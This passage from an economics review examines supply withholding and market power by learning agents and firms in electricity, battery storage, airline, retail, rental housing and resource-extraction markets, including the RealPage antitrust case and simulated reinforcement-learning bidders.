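Unlike real markets, the simulated market also had no rules against market power. Operators of real markets can estimate a conventional plant's costs from its fuel and engineering, and can limit or penalize offers far above those costs. Anunrojwong and colleagues cite California's market monitor, which put the average markup of price over cost at 2.5 to 3.6 per cent in 2021 to 2023. Li and Tesfatsion's thirtyfold gain shows what a pivotal seller could earn if nobody intervened. They also suggest that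 physical withholding may be harder to police, because a company's report of a breakdown is difficult to verify.

### How large a learner has to be

*Exploring market power using deep reinforcement learning for intelligent bidding strategies* (Kell, Forshaw and McGough, 2020) examines how much of a national market a learning agent must control before it can raise prices. The simulation modeled the United Kingdom's electricity market in 2018, with 60 generating companies and 1,085 power plants. In each run, one agent learned to bid for a single company or a group of companies, while the remaining companies offered their power at cost. The capacity under the agent's control ranged from 2,739 MW to 46,929 MW, the latter belonging to a group of six companies.

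With offers capped at £600 per MWh, the average price stayed between £70 and £100 when the learner controlled less than about 35 per cent of capacity, and jumped to between £170 and £220 above that level. The threshold is only approximate, because the price was still low when the learner controlled two companies with 23,427 MW and had already jumped when it controlled three with 31,818 MW. The largest single company, EDF Energy, had 14,763 MW, less than half the capacity of the three-company group.

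Kell and colleagues also report a lower threshold, at about 11 per cent of capacity, above which prices begin to rise by about a quarter. This finding is weaker because, as they acknowledge, the variation in price below 35 per cent may come from randomness in training.

A lower cap removed the effect. With offers capped at £150, about twice the average price in 2018, the average price stayed between £60 and £80 however much capacity the learner controlled. In further tests on the largest group, the average price began to rise once the cap exceeded about £190.

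Under the £600 cap, the agents mostly offered power at either the maximum price or zero. This makes sense under uniform pricing, because the offers at zero are sure to be accepted and earn the market price, while the offers at £600 push that price up.

These agents chose only their offer prices and could not declare a plant unavailable. Kell and colleagues left physical withholding for future work. But the agents could still keep power off the market, because a £600 offer that the operator rejects has the same effect as an idle plant.

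Two features of the design make the thresholds uncertain. First, the reward was the average market price, regardless of how much the learner sold or what its power cost to produce, so an agent had a reason to push up the price even at the expense of its own profit. The smallest company, which had the least to gain, offered power at £600 more often than the largest group did. Second, a single agent controlled each group of companies, so the experiment shows what a merged company or a perfectly disciplined cartel might do, but doesn't test whether separate agents would learn to cooperate.

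### Agents that trade in several markets

Much of the later work uses stronger learning methods but still gives agents a narrow choice. In *A Reinforcement Learning-based Transmission Expansion Framework Considering Strategic Bidding in Electricity Markets* (2026), for example, each generating company decides only how far above its cost to bid. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, found cases in which several learning bidders jointly restricted supply and kept prices above the competitive level, although nobody had instructed them to collude.

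In *Exploring Market Designs for Enhanced Flexibility Procurement with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zobernig, Fanta and colleagues (2025) let an agent choose both the price and the volume of its offers in four markets that run one after another. These were the main market for the next day's power, two markets for the reserves that keep the grid in balance, and one for redispatch. Redispatch is needed because the main auction in much of Europe ignores the limits of many power lines. When the accepted offers would overload a line, the grid operator pays some plants to produce less and others to produce more.

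Companies can exploit this arrangement through a strategy called inc-dec gaming. A plant behind a crowded line offers its power very cheaply in the main auction and sells electricity that the line cannot carry. It then collects money in the redispatch market for not producing that electricity. A plant on the other side of the line can withhold power from the main auction so that the operator has to buy it later at a higher price. A monitor that looks only for missing supply would overlook the first plant, which offers too much power.

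The agent learned inc-dec gaming by itself. Zobernig and colleagues first tested it on a two-market case for which an earlier study had calculated the most profitable strategy. When its choices were restricted to match that study, the agent arrived at the same strategy and earned 99.8 per cent of the calculated profit.

Learning was harder with four markets. An agent that trained on all four at once earned much less than one that started with a few and added the rest in stages. In one test, Zobernig and colleagues also let the grid operator use the same reserves for two purposes. The agent earned slightly less, even though it had as much local market power as before. The researchers suggest this was because it had become harder to trace which action led to which profit. A learning agent may miss some opportunities in a complicated market, though better training can help it find them.

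### Why a large battery does too little

A battery stores electricity that power plants generate. Its owner earns money by buying power when it is cheap and selling it when it is expensive. In California, for example, solar power makes electricity plentiful around midday, while demand peaks at about seven or eight in the evening. Batteries that move power from midday to the evening save fuel by replacing expensive evening generation with cheaper generation from earlier in the day.

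They also reduce the price difference that they live on. Suppose power costs 20 at midday and 100 in the evening. Each MWh that the battery buys raises the midday price by 1, and each MWh that it sells lowers the evening price by 1. If the battery loses no energy and moves z MWh, its profit is

z × [(100 − z) − (20 + z)] = z × (80 − 2z).

Many small batteries with separate owners would keep moving power until the two prices met at 60, which takes 40 MWh. A single owner of all the batteries would earn nothing by moving that much. That owner would maximize profit by moving only 20 MWh, which leaves prices of 40 and 80 and earns 800. This is half the competitive amount, as with the monopolist's output.

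The first MWh moved saves nearly 80 in generation costs, and the saving on each further MWh falls steadily to zero at the 40th. Moving all 40 MWh saves 1,600 in total. The single owner moves only 20 MWh but still saves 1,200, three quarters of the total, because the trades it skips are the least valuable.

A battery owner with market power withholds by charging less than it could at midday, which keeps its purchase price low, and discharging less than it could in the evening, which keeps its sale price high. The battery still runs every day, and its offers need not look extreme.

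### A cost that nobody else can see

A market monitor can compare a gas plant's offer with the price of gas. A battery uses no fuel, and the main cost of selling now is the opportunity cost of losing the chance to sell later, which hydropower operators also face when they decide whether to save water for next week. A battery owner may have to re-estimate this cost every few minutes.

An outsider can't see what price a battery's owner expects, so a refusal to sell at six in the evening may reflect an honest forecast of a higher price at eight or an attempt to keep the price up. Even if the price turns out to be lower at eight, the forecast may have been reasonable when the owner made it.

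Brock, Gadipudi and colleagues conclude in *Strategic Arbitrage in Electricity Markets* (2026) that grid operators lack a clear, testable way to recognize withholding by batteries. They expect a similar problem with companies that control large numbers of household devices, whose behaviour may be even harder to check. Anunrojwong and colleagues note that a direct ban on withholding would require the regulator to know what the battery should have done in each hour. California already applies its market power rules to batteries, but its market monitor reports that these rules have had very little effect on how much batteries charge and discharge.

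### What happens when fewer owners control the batteries

Brock and colleagues trained battery policies in a simulated market based on a standard test grid with a great deal of wind and solar power. The market had 48 identical batteries, each able to deliver 50 MW for three hours, for a total of 2.4 gigawatts. They divided the same 48 batteries among owners in ten ways, from one company owning all of them, to two companies owning 24 each, and so on to 48 owners with one battery each.

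A fairly simple formula set how much each battery charged or discharged, based on the time of day, week and year, the latest unexpected change in demand, and the battery's level of charge. Brock and colleagues first trained the whole fleet to minimize the entire system's fuel cost. For every ownership arrangement, they then started from this policy and trained each owner's batteries to maximize that owner's revenue, minus what it paid for power.

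The training therefore began from the behaviour that was best for society. When one owner held all the batteries, they came to charge and discharge more slowly, which left larger differences between high and low prices. This slowing was greater the larger each owner's share of the fleet. As ownership became more concentrated, total revenue from storage rose and fuel savings fell. With 48 separate owners, both figures were close to those of the policy that minimized fuel costs. The batteries were the same in every version, so only the change in ownership can explain the difference.

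The experiment also makes it unusually easy to distinguish unilateral from joint restriction. Each battery's policy responded to demand, the calendar and its own charge, none of which depended on what other owners had done. An owner could not punish a rival for selling too much, so the slower charging cannot have been tacit collusion that relied on the threat of punishment.

The simulation is weaker evidence about what a program would learn in a real market. Brock and colleagues used an exact mathematical model of how prices respond to each battery to calculate which change in policy would raise revenue. They say they aimed to find the equilibrium, not to imitate learning. A deployed agent would have to discover the price effect from noisy data. The simulation also left out the limits of power lines, which can give a battery extra influence over local prices, and assumed that batteries waste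 no energy.

### How much the savings shrink

Anunrojwong and colleagues worked out mathematically how far a profit-seeking battery departs from the behaviour that minimizes generation costs. Their model has no learning agents and uses the two stages usual in American power markets. A day-ahead market settles most of the next day's supply using a demand forecast, and a real-time market covers the difference between forecast and actual demand. Only some power plants are fast enough to adjust in real time.

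A single large battery distorts the market in three ways. It withholds between a third and a half of the predictable discharge that would be best for the system. It shifts up to half of the remaining discharge from the day-ahead market to the real-time market. And when real-time demand differs from the forecast, it responds only half as strongly as it should.

Delaying some sales until real time is profitable because the day-ahead price is already settled by then. Extra power sold in real time lowers the real-time price but doesn't reduce what the battery earned the day before. By splitting its sales between the two markets, the owner lowers the price in each by less than if it sold everything there.

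If k is the share of power plants that can adjust in real time, the battery withholds a share of

(2 − k) / (4 − k)

of the ideal predictable discharge, and it moves k/2 of what it does discharge into real time. When almost all plants are slow, it withholds half and delays nothing. When almost all are fast, it withholds a third and delays half of the rest. A grid with more flexible plants therefore suffers less from missing supply and more from late supply.

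A single profit-seeking battery still lowers generation costs compared with having no battery, achieving between 75 and 88.9 per cent of the savings that an ideally run battery would. In the example with midday and evening prices of 20 and 100, it achieves exactly 75 per cent.

Competition between owners quickly improves the outcome. Anunrojwong and colleagues fitted the model to prices and demand in California and Texas in 2024, and their results imply the following shares of the possible savings.

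| Competing batteries | Lowest possible share in any market | California | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0% | 85.0% | 78.9% |
| 2 | 88.9% | 95.5% | 91.7% |
| 3 | 93.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% |
| 5 | 97.2% | 99.2% | 98.1% |

Texas does worse because fewer of its plants can adjust cheaply in real time. Limits on the size of the batteries did not change the pattern, and a small fleet did less harm because its owner had less to withhold. Even a single owner of a fleet whose power equals a fifth of California's peak demand would achieve about 97 per cent of the savings that fleet could provide.

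These figures are reassuring only if the owners compete. The model assumes that each owner chooses its own best response, which rules out jointly restricting supply. In Abada and Lambin's experiments, however, the learning programs that ran competing batteries ended up with profits above the competitive level. The model also treats California and Texas as single markets without congested power lines. A state with dozens of battery owners may have only one or two behind a particular bottleneck.

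### Two remedies that disappoint

The delay until real time is the easiest of the three distortions to see, since it shows up in public market data, so a regulator might try to ban it. Anunrojwong and colleagues prove that forbidding batteries to plan any discharge for the real-time market, and letting them use it only to respond to surprises, makes things worse. The owner can no longer divide its sales between two markets, so it withholds more in the one that is left. With California's mix of plants, their formulas imply that a single battery would go from withholding 36 per cent of the ideal discharge to 50 per cent. Generation costs rise, the battery's profit falls, and the only ones who gain in the model are owners of power plants that sell at the higher evening prices.

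A regulator could instead pay battery operators a subsidy for each unit of energy their batteries are expected to discharge. This may reduce generation costs, but Anunrojwong and colleagues show that the reduction can never exceed the cost of the subsidy. The subsidy might still be worthwhile for another reason, such as cutting emissions.

Financial traders don't solve the problem either. In many markets, traders without plants or batteries can bet on the gap between day-ahead and real-time prices. In the model, their bets narrow this gap, but the batteries respond by moving less power overall, and system costs rise. A narrow price gap would therefore mislead a regulator who took it as a sign of healthy competition.

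### Batteries in real markets

Total battery capacity is now large enough for these questions to matter outside simulations. By March 2026, California and Texas each had more than 15 gigawatts of batteries, compared with demand on a typical day of roughly 20 to 40 gigawatts in California and 40 to 70 in Texas.

In Australia, companies may change their offers during the day, which is called rebidding. Anunrojwong and colleagues describe a case in which the owner of a 100 MW battery twice moved capacity from the lowest permitted price to a very high one. Their source is the Australian Energy Regulator's *Electricity prices above $5,000/MWh*, a report on the first three months of 2023. The new price was $10,000 per MWh on 16 March, after a power plant broke down, and $15,000 on 17 March, after the price forecast changed. The battery set the market price, and the regulator concluded that the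 episode highlighted the market power that batteries may have at certain times.

RenewEconomy's *The big battery being used to push electricity prices to the market* names the company as AGL and the battery as Wandoan, in Queensland. At 4.44 pm on 17 March, AGL raised the offer price of 65 MW of the battery's capacity to about $15,000. Shortly before six, the market needed only between 8 and 80 MW of expensive capacity to meet the last of its demand, so 65 MW was enough to affect the price. AGL had also withdrawn 105 MW of low-priced capacity at a coal plant that afternoon, citing a technical reason.

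The high offer fits the definition of economic withholding but doesn't prove that it occurred. The Australian Energy Regulator attributed the high prices partly to heatwaves, and demand in Queensland was close to a record on 17 March. A battery of this kind runs empty in about an hour and a half at full power, so a careful owner without market power might also have saved its charge that evening for when supply was tightest. An owner would give AGL's stated reason, a change in the forecast price, whether or not it was withholding supply. It is unclear whether a trader or a bidding program chose the new price.

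In *Comparative Withholding Behavior Analysis of Historical Energy Storage Bids in California*, Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2025) examined battery bids from July 2023 to October 2024. The bids generally followed market prices, but during price spikes they rose sharply and owners withheld more capacity. Ma and colleagues also compared the bids with those that would have been best with perfect knowledge of later prices, and found extensive economic withholding.

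However, an owner who doesn't know when the price will peak has good reason to keep some charge in reserve, and this looks like withholding when compared with a plan made with perfect knowledge of prices. The link between price spikes and high bids is also ambiguous. High bids may have caused some of the spikes, but owners who saw a spike coming would also have raised their bids. Ma and colleagues interpret the pattern as a sign that owners can anticipate price surges.

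Anunrojwong and colleagues discuss a report by California's grid operator that found another pattern their model predicts. In the day-ahead market, batteries on average asked for far more than the market price, so they were unlikely to sell much there, but their real-time offers were much closer to the market price. An owner might bid this way to move sales into real time and keep the price from falling. An owner with no influence on prices might do the same if it expected better opportunities in real time or wanted to keep its charge for emergencies.

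Bid records show prices and quantities but not how they were chosen, so the Californian patterns could come from human traders, fixed rules or learning programs. To find out whether a learning program was responsible, a regulator would need the program itself, or at least the forecasts it used when making each offer.

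## Inventory, perishable goods and rented homes

Shops, airlines and landlords routinely hold back stock, as a battery owner does when waiting for a better price. Much of this is harmless, and some of it helps buyers. A wholesaler keeps spare parts for customers with service contracts because it could lose those contracts if it ran out. A month before departure, an airline holds back some seats for travellers who will book late and pay more.

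Waiting can make sense even when the later buyer may never turn up. Suppose an airline has one seat left and somebody offers 100 for it today. The airline thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a business traveller will pay 300 for it tomorrow. Keeping the seat is worth 180 on average, so the airline turns down the 100. Four times in ten the plane leaves with the seat empty and the person who offered 100 stays at home, but any price taker with the same forecast would have made the same choice. A PYMNTS article drawing on work by Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol calls this the option value of spare capacity and applies the idea to empty apartments, self-storage and cloud computing.

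### One refusal, two meanings

Turning a customer away can also be a method of raising the price. Imagine a route with a single airline and two selling days. Today's customers book today or not at all, tomorrow's customers book tomorrow, and filling a seat costs the airline nothing. Demand is

today's price = 100 − seats sold today,

tomorrow's price = 140 − seats sold tomorrow.

The airline earns the most by selling 50 seats today at a price of 50 and 70 seats tomorrow at a price of 70, because marginal revenue reaches zero at those quantities. It follows this plan, and turns away a customer who offers 45 today, whether the plane has 120 seats or 160.

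If many small sellers held the same seats and had the same forecasts, each would sell on whichever day paid more. Together they would shift seats between the days until the two prices matched.

| | Sold today | Sold tomorrow | Empty seats | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 seats, small sellers | 40 at 60 | 80 at 60 | 0 | 7,200 |
| 120 seats, one airline | 50 at 50 | 70 at 70 | 0 | 7,400 |
| 160 seats, small sellers | 60 at 40 | 100 at 40 | 0 | 6,400 |
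| 160 seats, one airline | 50 at 50 | 70 at 70 | 40 | 7,400 |

On the 120-seat plane, the small sellers would also turn down 45, since they can get 60 tomorrow. On the 160-seat plane they would accept it, because a seat kept for tomorrow would sell for only 40. The airline still refuses, because one more sale would lower the price of its other seats, so 40 seats fly empty. The people who would have filled those seats valued them at 2,100 in total.

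Asking what a price taker would have done therefore tells the two planes apart, but only if the forecast of tomorrow's price assumes that nobody holds seats back to support it. That forecast is 40. The airline with 160 seats could truthfully say that seats will sell for 70 tomorrow and use this to justify saving them, but the price will be 70 only because the airline plans to restrict sales tomorrow too.

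### Making patient buyers hurry

Many real customers wait to buy winter coats because they know the price falls in January. A seller can respond by stocking too few coats for the sale. Qian Liu and Garrett van Ryzin analysed this strategy, called capacity rationing, in *Strategic Capacity Rationing to Induce Early Purchases* (2008).

Suppose a shop has ten customers who value a coat at 100 and ten who value it at 40, and coats cost nothing to make. If the shop announces a sale at 40 and stocks enough for everyone, all twenty customers wait for it and the shop earns 800. If the shop always charges 100, it sells ten coats and earns 1,000.

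If the shop stocks only 15 coats, a keen customer who waits has roughly an even chance of a bargain worth 60 to her. If she dislikes risk so much that this chance is worth only 15 to her, she will pay up to 85 today. The shop then earns 850 from its keen customers and 200 from the last five coats, a total of 1,050. Five people who would have paid 40 go without, because the shop deliberately keeps coats scarce to persuade keen customers to pay 85.

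The strategy depends on how buyers feel about risk. A customer who didn't mind risk would value the same chance at 30 and pay only 70 today, so the shop would earn 900 and do better without a sale. Liu and van Ryzin found that the best amount of rationing depends on buyers' aversion to risk and on how far the price drops. They found that competition weakens the strategy, and that it stops working above a certain number of firms.

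A learning agent could discover capacity rationing only if its customers reacted to the risk of a shortage. In a simulation where customers look only at today's price, stocking less for the sale just means selling fewer units. Even with more realistic customers, the reward for leaving shelves empty this January might not arrive until next winter, when shoppers remember and buy early, and the agent would have to connect that reward to the earlier shortage.

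### Why a seller of lasting goods may fail to restrict sales

Patient buyers can also undermine a restriction on supply. In *Durability and Monopoly* (1972), the economist Ronald Coase argued that a sole seller of a long-lasting good struggles to keep the price up, because it can't stop itself from selling more later and buyers can wait until it does.

In a simple example, 100 buyers each want one such item, and the values they place on it are spread evenly from 0 to 100. The items cost nothing to make, so the seller would earn the most by selling 50 of them at 50 and then stopping. But after those sales, the seller can earn more by offering the item to the remaining 50 buyers at 25. It then has the same reason to cut the price again. Buyers who expect these price cuts won't pay 50 on the first day.

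Rawat calculated how much a seller loses by being unable to commit to a price. When the results are scaled to the example, a seller who can commit to a price of 50 earns 2,500. A seller who can't commit and has two periods to sell in opens at about 47 and still earns 93 per cent of the 2,500, if everybody values money next period at 90 per cent of money now. With 200 periods and next period's money valued at 99 per cent, the seller opens at 11.5 and earns only 23 per cent of it. Software that can change a price every hour may therefore reduce its owner's earnings, unless buyers have some reason to trust that the price won't fall.

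Rawat's calculation works backwards from the last period using known equations, so no agent learned this behaviour in it. Rawat also ran a self-improving algorithm on a much smaller version of the problem. The algorithm repeatedly played both the seller and the buyer, and became more likely to make choices that would have given it better results in earlier rounds. The seller could open at 100 or 150, and the buyer valued the good at 100 or 200. Opening at 150 is better for the seller if more than half of buyers have the high value.

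The algorithm chose correctly when at most 40 per cent or at least 80 per cent of buyers had the high value. When 60 per cent did, it opened at 150 only about 60 per cent of the time. The game had only two periods, too few for the price to collapse, so the experiment doesn't test Coase's prediction.

A seller can escape the problem by renting the goods out. It still owns every unit, so a later price cut would reduce its income from all of them. Rawat cites a 1982 proof by Jeremy Bulow that a monopolist in this position prefers renting to selling. Landlords can therefore keep prices up more easily than developers who sell homes.

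### Two learning sellers with expiring stock

*Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets* (Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi, 2024) tests learning agents that sell a fixed stock before a deadline, as airlines and hotels do. The simulation shows whether two agents learn to leave part of their stock unsold. It can't show capacity rationing or Coase's effect, because its customers never wait for a better price.

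Two identical sellers each had 8,800 units to sell over 20 periods, after which leftovers were worthless. In each period, both sellers saw the previous prices and remaining stocks, then set new prices simultaneously. Customers bought from one seller, the other or neither. Each unit sold cost its seller 1.

If each seller maximizes its own profit given what the other does, both charge 1.69 and sell 440 units a period, which uses up their stock. If they maximize their combined profit, both charge 1.93 and sell 365. Each then throws away 1,500 units, or 17 per cent of its stock, and earns about 11 per cent more.

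These benchmarks make unsold stock unusually easy to interpret. Demand was the same in every period, so neither seller had a reason to save units for later. Neither could gain by withholding units alone, because the competitive outcome already sells everything. Unsold units therefore suggest that the sellers restricted supply together or learned poorly.

Friedrich and colleagues trained 100 pairs of agents with DQN and 100 with PPO. DQN is Q-learning with a neural network in place of a table of estimates, and PPO adjusts the policy directly. On a scale where 0 means competitive profits and 1 means fully collusive profits, the PPO pairs averaged 0.43 towards the end of training and the DQN pairs averaged 0.23.

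The sellers probably restricted supply only mildly to reach these scores. Under the paper's demand formula, two sellers holding a steady price that scored 0.43 would leave 4 to 5 per cent of their stock unsold. The first small cuts in sales raise profit quickly, so a pair can collect much of the extra profit while wasting fairly little.

Both kinds of agent first settled near the competitive price, and their prices rose together only later, as the agents explored less and became more predictable to each other. So the high prices didn't come from agents picking at random, which would also have looked collusive because most of the 15 prices available were above the competitive level. Friedrich and colleagues also found collusion when they let the agents choose much lower prices.

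In theory, two rational sellers couldn't keep prices high in this market. Neither can punish a price cut made in the last period, so both cut then. That leaves them nothing to lose by cutting in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. The DQN agents instead raised their prices gradually in the early periods and cut them only shortly before the deadline.

To find out what held the prices up, Friedrich and colleagues forced one DQN agent to cut its price partway through. Its rival responded with a small cut, and both soon returned to their earlier prices. This punishment was mild, but it was enough to make the first cut pointless. Over the whole run, the agent that made the cut neither gained nor lost profit from it, and its rival lost 0.2 per cent of its profit.

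Agents with smaller stocks competed more. The competitive price rises as stock shrinks, and it equals the collusive price once each seller has only 365 units per period, so sellers that are already short of goods gain nothing by creating a shortage. Agents colluded more when there were more periods before the deadline, because they had more time to respond to a price cut.

### Higher rents or fuller buildings

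An apartment lasts for decades, but each month of its use is perishable, like a seat on a flight. If the apartment is empty in March, the landlord can't rent out that month later. Even so, a landlord who wants to maximize revenue may prefer to leave some apartments empty. Suppose a building of 100 apartments can fill 98 at a monthly rent of 1,500 or 94 at 1,600. It would earn 147,000 a month at the lower rent and 150,400 at the higher one, so software that maximizes revenue would recommend 1,600.

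An empty apartment doesn't prove that the landlord is withholding it to push up market rents, though. A one-year lease at 1,500 a month brings in 18,000, while one empty month followed by eleven months at 1,650 brings in 18,150. A small landlord who expects rents to rise that much within a month would wait, even with no influence over the market.

The main real-world case involves RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords. The White House's *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) estimated that landlords use a RealPage algorithm for nearly one in four rentals in multifamily buildings. Drawing on the company's filings and publicity, *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) describes software that forecasts supply and demand, estimates how strongly renters respond to price, and calculates a rent.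 Managers reportedly accept 80 to 90 per cent of its recommendations.

When one building raises its rent, some of its tenants move next door, but landlords lose fewer tenants when every building in the neighbourhood raises its rent, because there is nowhere cheaper to go. If the software estimates the losses from one building's increase, it recommends the rent that suits a landlord acting alone. If it instead estimates the losses from a neighbourhood-wide increase, it recommends the rent that suits a cartel, which is higher and leaves more apartments empty. Calder-Wang and Kim say it remains unclear which estimate RealPage's software was making.

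### What rents and vacancies reveal

Calder-Wang and Kim studied yearly rents and occupancy from 2005 to 2019 in the 50 largest American metropolitan areas. They used survey archives, press releases and social media to work out by hand which management companies had adopted pricing software and when. By 2019, about a quarter of the buildings in their data used it.

During the recession of 2008 to 2010, buildings with the software charged lower rents and had fewer vacancies than similar buildings without it. This is the opposite of withholding supply, and suggests that the software helped managers react to weak demand. In the recovery of 2014 to 2016, buildings with the software had higher rents and more vacancies than similar buildings without it. Landlords who react quickly to a boom would produce that pattern, but so would landlords who restrict supply together.

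Where more buildings nearby used the same software, users charged higher rents and had more empty apartments. Quick reactions alone can't explain this, because they would move rents and occupancy in the same direction as more buildings joined, but higher costs in those neighbourhoods might. Neighbours who used a competing program had no statistically significant effect.

| Finding | If each landlord prices for itself | If users of the same software price jointly |
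|---|---|---|
| Lower rents and fewer vacancies in the recession | Expected from faster reactions | Not expected |
| Higher rents and more vacancies in the recovery | Expected from faster reactions | Expected |
| Higher rents and more vacancies where more neighbours use the same software | Not expected, unless costs are higher there | Expected |
| No clear effect from neighbours using a competing program | Expected | Expected, if coordination runs through the software |

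Calder-Wang and Kim then estimated how renters in ten cities choose between buildings, and used the estimates to test two explanations of the rents. A model in which landlords using the same program maximize their joint profit fit better than one in which each landlord maximizes its own. Before RealPage bought the rival program LRO in 2017, this held separately for users of LRO and users of RealPage's YieldStar. Calder-Wang and Kim found no significant sign of coordination between the two groups.

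They estimate that the extra markup was $25 per apartment per month in 2019. Across the 4.2 million apartments they count as using the software, this comes to nearly $1.3 billion a year, although they report about $1.5 billion.

The PYMNTS article offers a reason why the monthly figure is so small. When nearby buildings are nearly full, they have little room for tenants who leave over a rent increase. A landlord can therefore raise rent without much fear of losing tenants to neighbouring landlords, and gains little extra by coordinating with them.

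The test of joint pricing shows only which of two models fits better, and it depends on having estimated renters' choices correctly. Calder-Wang and Kim had no access to the software, and say that they cannot explain how the coordination arises or judge whether it is legal. Sharing data might also change rents without collusion, since a landlord who learns from neighbours' records that demand is strong may raise the rent purely out of self-interest. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) try to separate this effect from joint pricing in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*.

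### The case against RealPage

The US Justice Department and several states sued RealPage in August 2024, and added six landlords as defendants in January 2025. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), the government alleged that landlords supplied confidential records of leases, applications and occupancy, which RealPage's software used to recommend rents to competing landlords. The government also accused RealPage of designing the software to align competitors' prices, and of monopolizing the market for such software.

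Some of the alleged features pushed rents upward. The software would not recommend a rent below a floor derived from competitors' data, but it could recommend one above the ceiling derived from the same data. Another feature raised the recommended rent once a building reached its target occupancy.

RealPage denied breaking the law. When the government sued, the company told Bloomberg Government that its software was "purposely built to be legally compliant". It also argued, in statements quoted by Calder-Wang and Kim, that landlords could follow, change or ignore its recommendations, and that a building's own supply and demand mattered much more than a competitor's rents. When it settled, RealPage complained of "a great deal of misinformation" about its software, National Mortgage Professional reported.

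The two sides announced a settlement in November 2025. RealPage paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing, according to Rico (2025) of the Associated Press. A federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement in May 2026. No trial took place, so no court decided whether the allegations were true.

Most terms in the Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) concern data. With narrow exceptions, RealPage's software may not use competitors' confidential records when it recommends a rent. RealPage may still train its models on such records if they are at least 12 months old and don't come from current leases. The software must allow recommendations to fall below the floor by as much as they can rise above the ceiling. A monitor checks compliance for three years, and the judgment lasts up to seven.

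One term deals directly with withholding by barring any RealPage product that "reduces the target number of leases", except for rounding. The target is the number of apartments that should be let by a given date. If a building needs ten new tenants this month, the software recommends a rent likely to attract ten. If it lowered the target to eight, the recommended rent would go up and two more apartments would probably stay empty. The ban shows that the government saw the target as a way to raise rents, but it doesn't establish that RealPage's software lowered targets to create scarcity.

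The rest of the litigation continued after RealPage settled. North Carolina's own case was still active in May 2026, WSOC-TV reported. That July, the Justice Department (2026) filed a proposed settlement with Willow Bridge, another of the landlords.

The RealPage settlement targets coordination between landlords but leaves each one free to choose how full to keep its buildings. A company that runs several buildings in one neighbourhood can still gain by raising rents alone. If it raises the rent in one building, some tenants who leave will move into another of its buildings, so it loses less than a landlord with a single building would. Software trained only on that company's own records could learn to recommend the higher rent without any competitor's cooperation.

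## Extracting a finite resource over time

The owner of an oil field can sell next year whatever it leaves underground today, whereas a landlord can never recover the rent on an apartment that stood empty last month. Owners of mines, oil fields and aquifers, like battery owners, therefore have a reason to hold back supply that doesn't depend on market power.

### When waiting pays

Suppose a small owner can sell a barrel today for 60, extraction costs 10, and money in the bank earns 25 per cent by next period. Selling now leaves 50, which grows to 62.5. Waiting is better only if next period's price is above 72.5. If many owners expect a higher price than that, they hold back today, which raises today's price and lowers the later one. If they expect less, they sell today and the prices move the other way. The shifting stops when both choices pay the same:

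p₂ − c = (1 + r) × (p₁ − c),

where p₁ and p₂ are the prices in the two periods, c is the extraction cost per unit and r is the interest rate. This is Hotelling's rule, after the economist Harold Hotelling, who published it in 1931. Under competition, the price net of extraction cost rises at the rate of interest. The rule applies only if the resource is scarce over time. When it is abundant, as Templeton and Wood (2023) note in *Experimental Tests of Hotelling's Rule about Non-Renewable Resource Prices*, the net price doesn't rise whatever the interest rate is.

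A sole owner makes the same comparison using marginal revenue instead of price, so its marginal revenue net of extraction cost rises at the interest rate. An agent rewarded for revenue would leave out the extraction cost.

### Eighty units, then 120

In a two-period example market, price = 100 − quantity in each period. Extraction costs nothing, and anything left after the second period is worthless. The discount factor is 0.8, so 1 received next period is worth 0.8 today, equivalent to an interest rate of 25 per cent.

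If many small owners hold 80 units between them, Hotelling's rule requires

100 − q₁ = 0.8 × (100 − q₂), with q₁ + q₂ = 80.

They extract 46.7 units and then 33.3, at prices of 53.3 and 66.7.

A sole owner who copied this plan would be missing an opportunity. Its marginal revenue would be 6.7 in the first period and 33.3 in the second, and the second figure is worth 26.7 today. Moving one unit to the second period would gain it about 20. It should keep moving units until

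100 − 2q₁ = 0.8 × (100 − 2q₂),

which gives 41.1 units and then 38.9.

With 120 units, the small owners extract 64.4 in the first period and 55.6 in the second. The sole owner extracts 50 in each period and leaves the other 20 in the ground, because marginal revenue reaches zero at 50, as it does for a monopolist in a single period.

| Stock and owners | First period | Second period | Left in the ground | Revenue in today's money |
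|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 units, many owners | 46.7 at 53.3 | 33.3 at 66.7 | 0 | 4,267 |
| 80 units, one owner | 41.1 at 58.9 | 38.9 at 61.1 | 0 | 4,322 |
| 120 units, many owners | 64.4 at 35.6 | 55.6 at 44.4 | 0 | 4,267 |
| 120 units, one owner | 50 at 50 | 50 at 50 | 20 | 4,500 |

*The two competitive revenues match only because 80 and 120 are equally far from 100.*

The sole owner withholds supply whether it starts with 80 units or 120. With 80, it turns away a buyer who offers 55 today, even though a unit kept for next period will sell for only 61.1, which is worth 48.9 now. This delay costs society about 28 in today's money, since every unit still reaches a buyer. With 120 units, the loss is about 828, nearly all of it because 20 units are never sold.

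How much the owner abandons also depends on how long it can keep selling. With a third period of the same demand, the owner of 120 units would extract them all. A developer who trains an extraction agent in simulated runs has to choose how long each run lasts, and runs that are too short could produce an agent that abandons part of the stock.

### Where a monopolist changes nothing

Stiglitz (1976) proved in *Monopoly and the Rate of Extraction of Exhaustible Resources* that a sole owner extracts a resource at the same pace as a competitive market if extraction costs nothing and the price elasticity of demand is the same at every price and in every period. The elasticity has to be above one, because otherwise the owner could always earn more by selling less.

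With an elasticity of 2, for example, marginal revenue is always half the price. If the price rises by 25 per cent, so does marginal revenue, and the competitive plan already satisfies the monopolist's rule. Both kinds of owner would extract 48.8 of the 80 units in the first period and 31.2 in the second. With the straight-line demand used above, elasticity at the competitive prices rises from 1.1 to 2, so buyers are more sensitive to price in the second period. The sole owner gains by waiting because it can sell extra units then with a smaller percentage cut in price.

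The equality no longer holds when extraction is costly. With an elasticity of 2, a sole owner paces its sales like a price taker whose costs had doubled. Higher costs favour waiting, because delaying an expense reduces its present value. If elasticity falls over time, however, a sole owner wants to extract faster than competitors would. Stiglitz points out that speculators would then buy the resource early and store it, which would undo the effect if storage were cheap enough.

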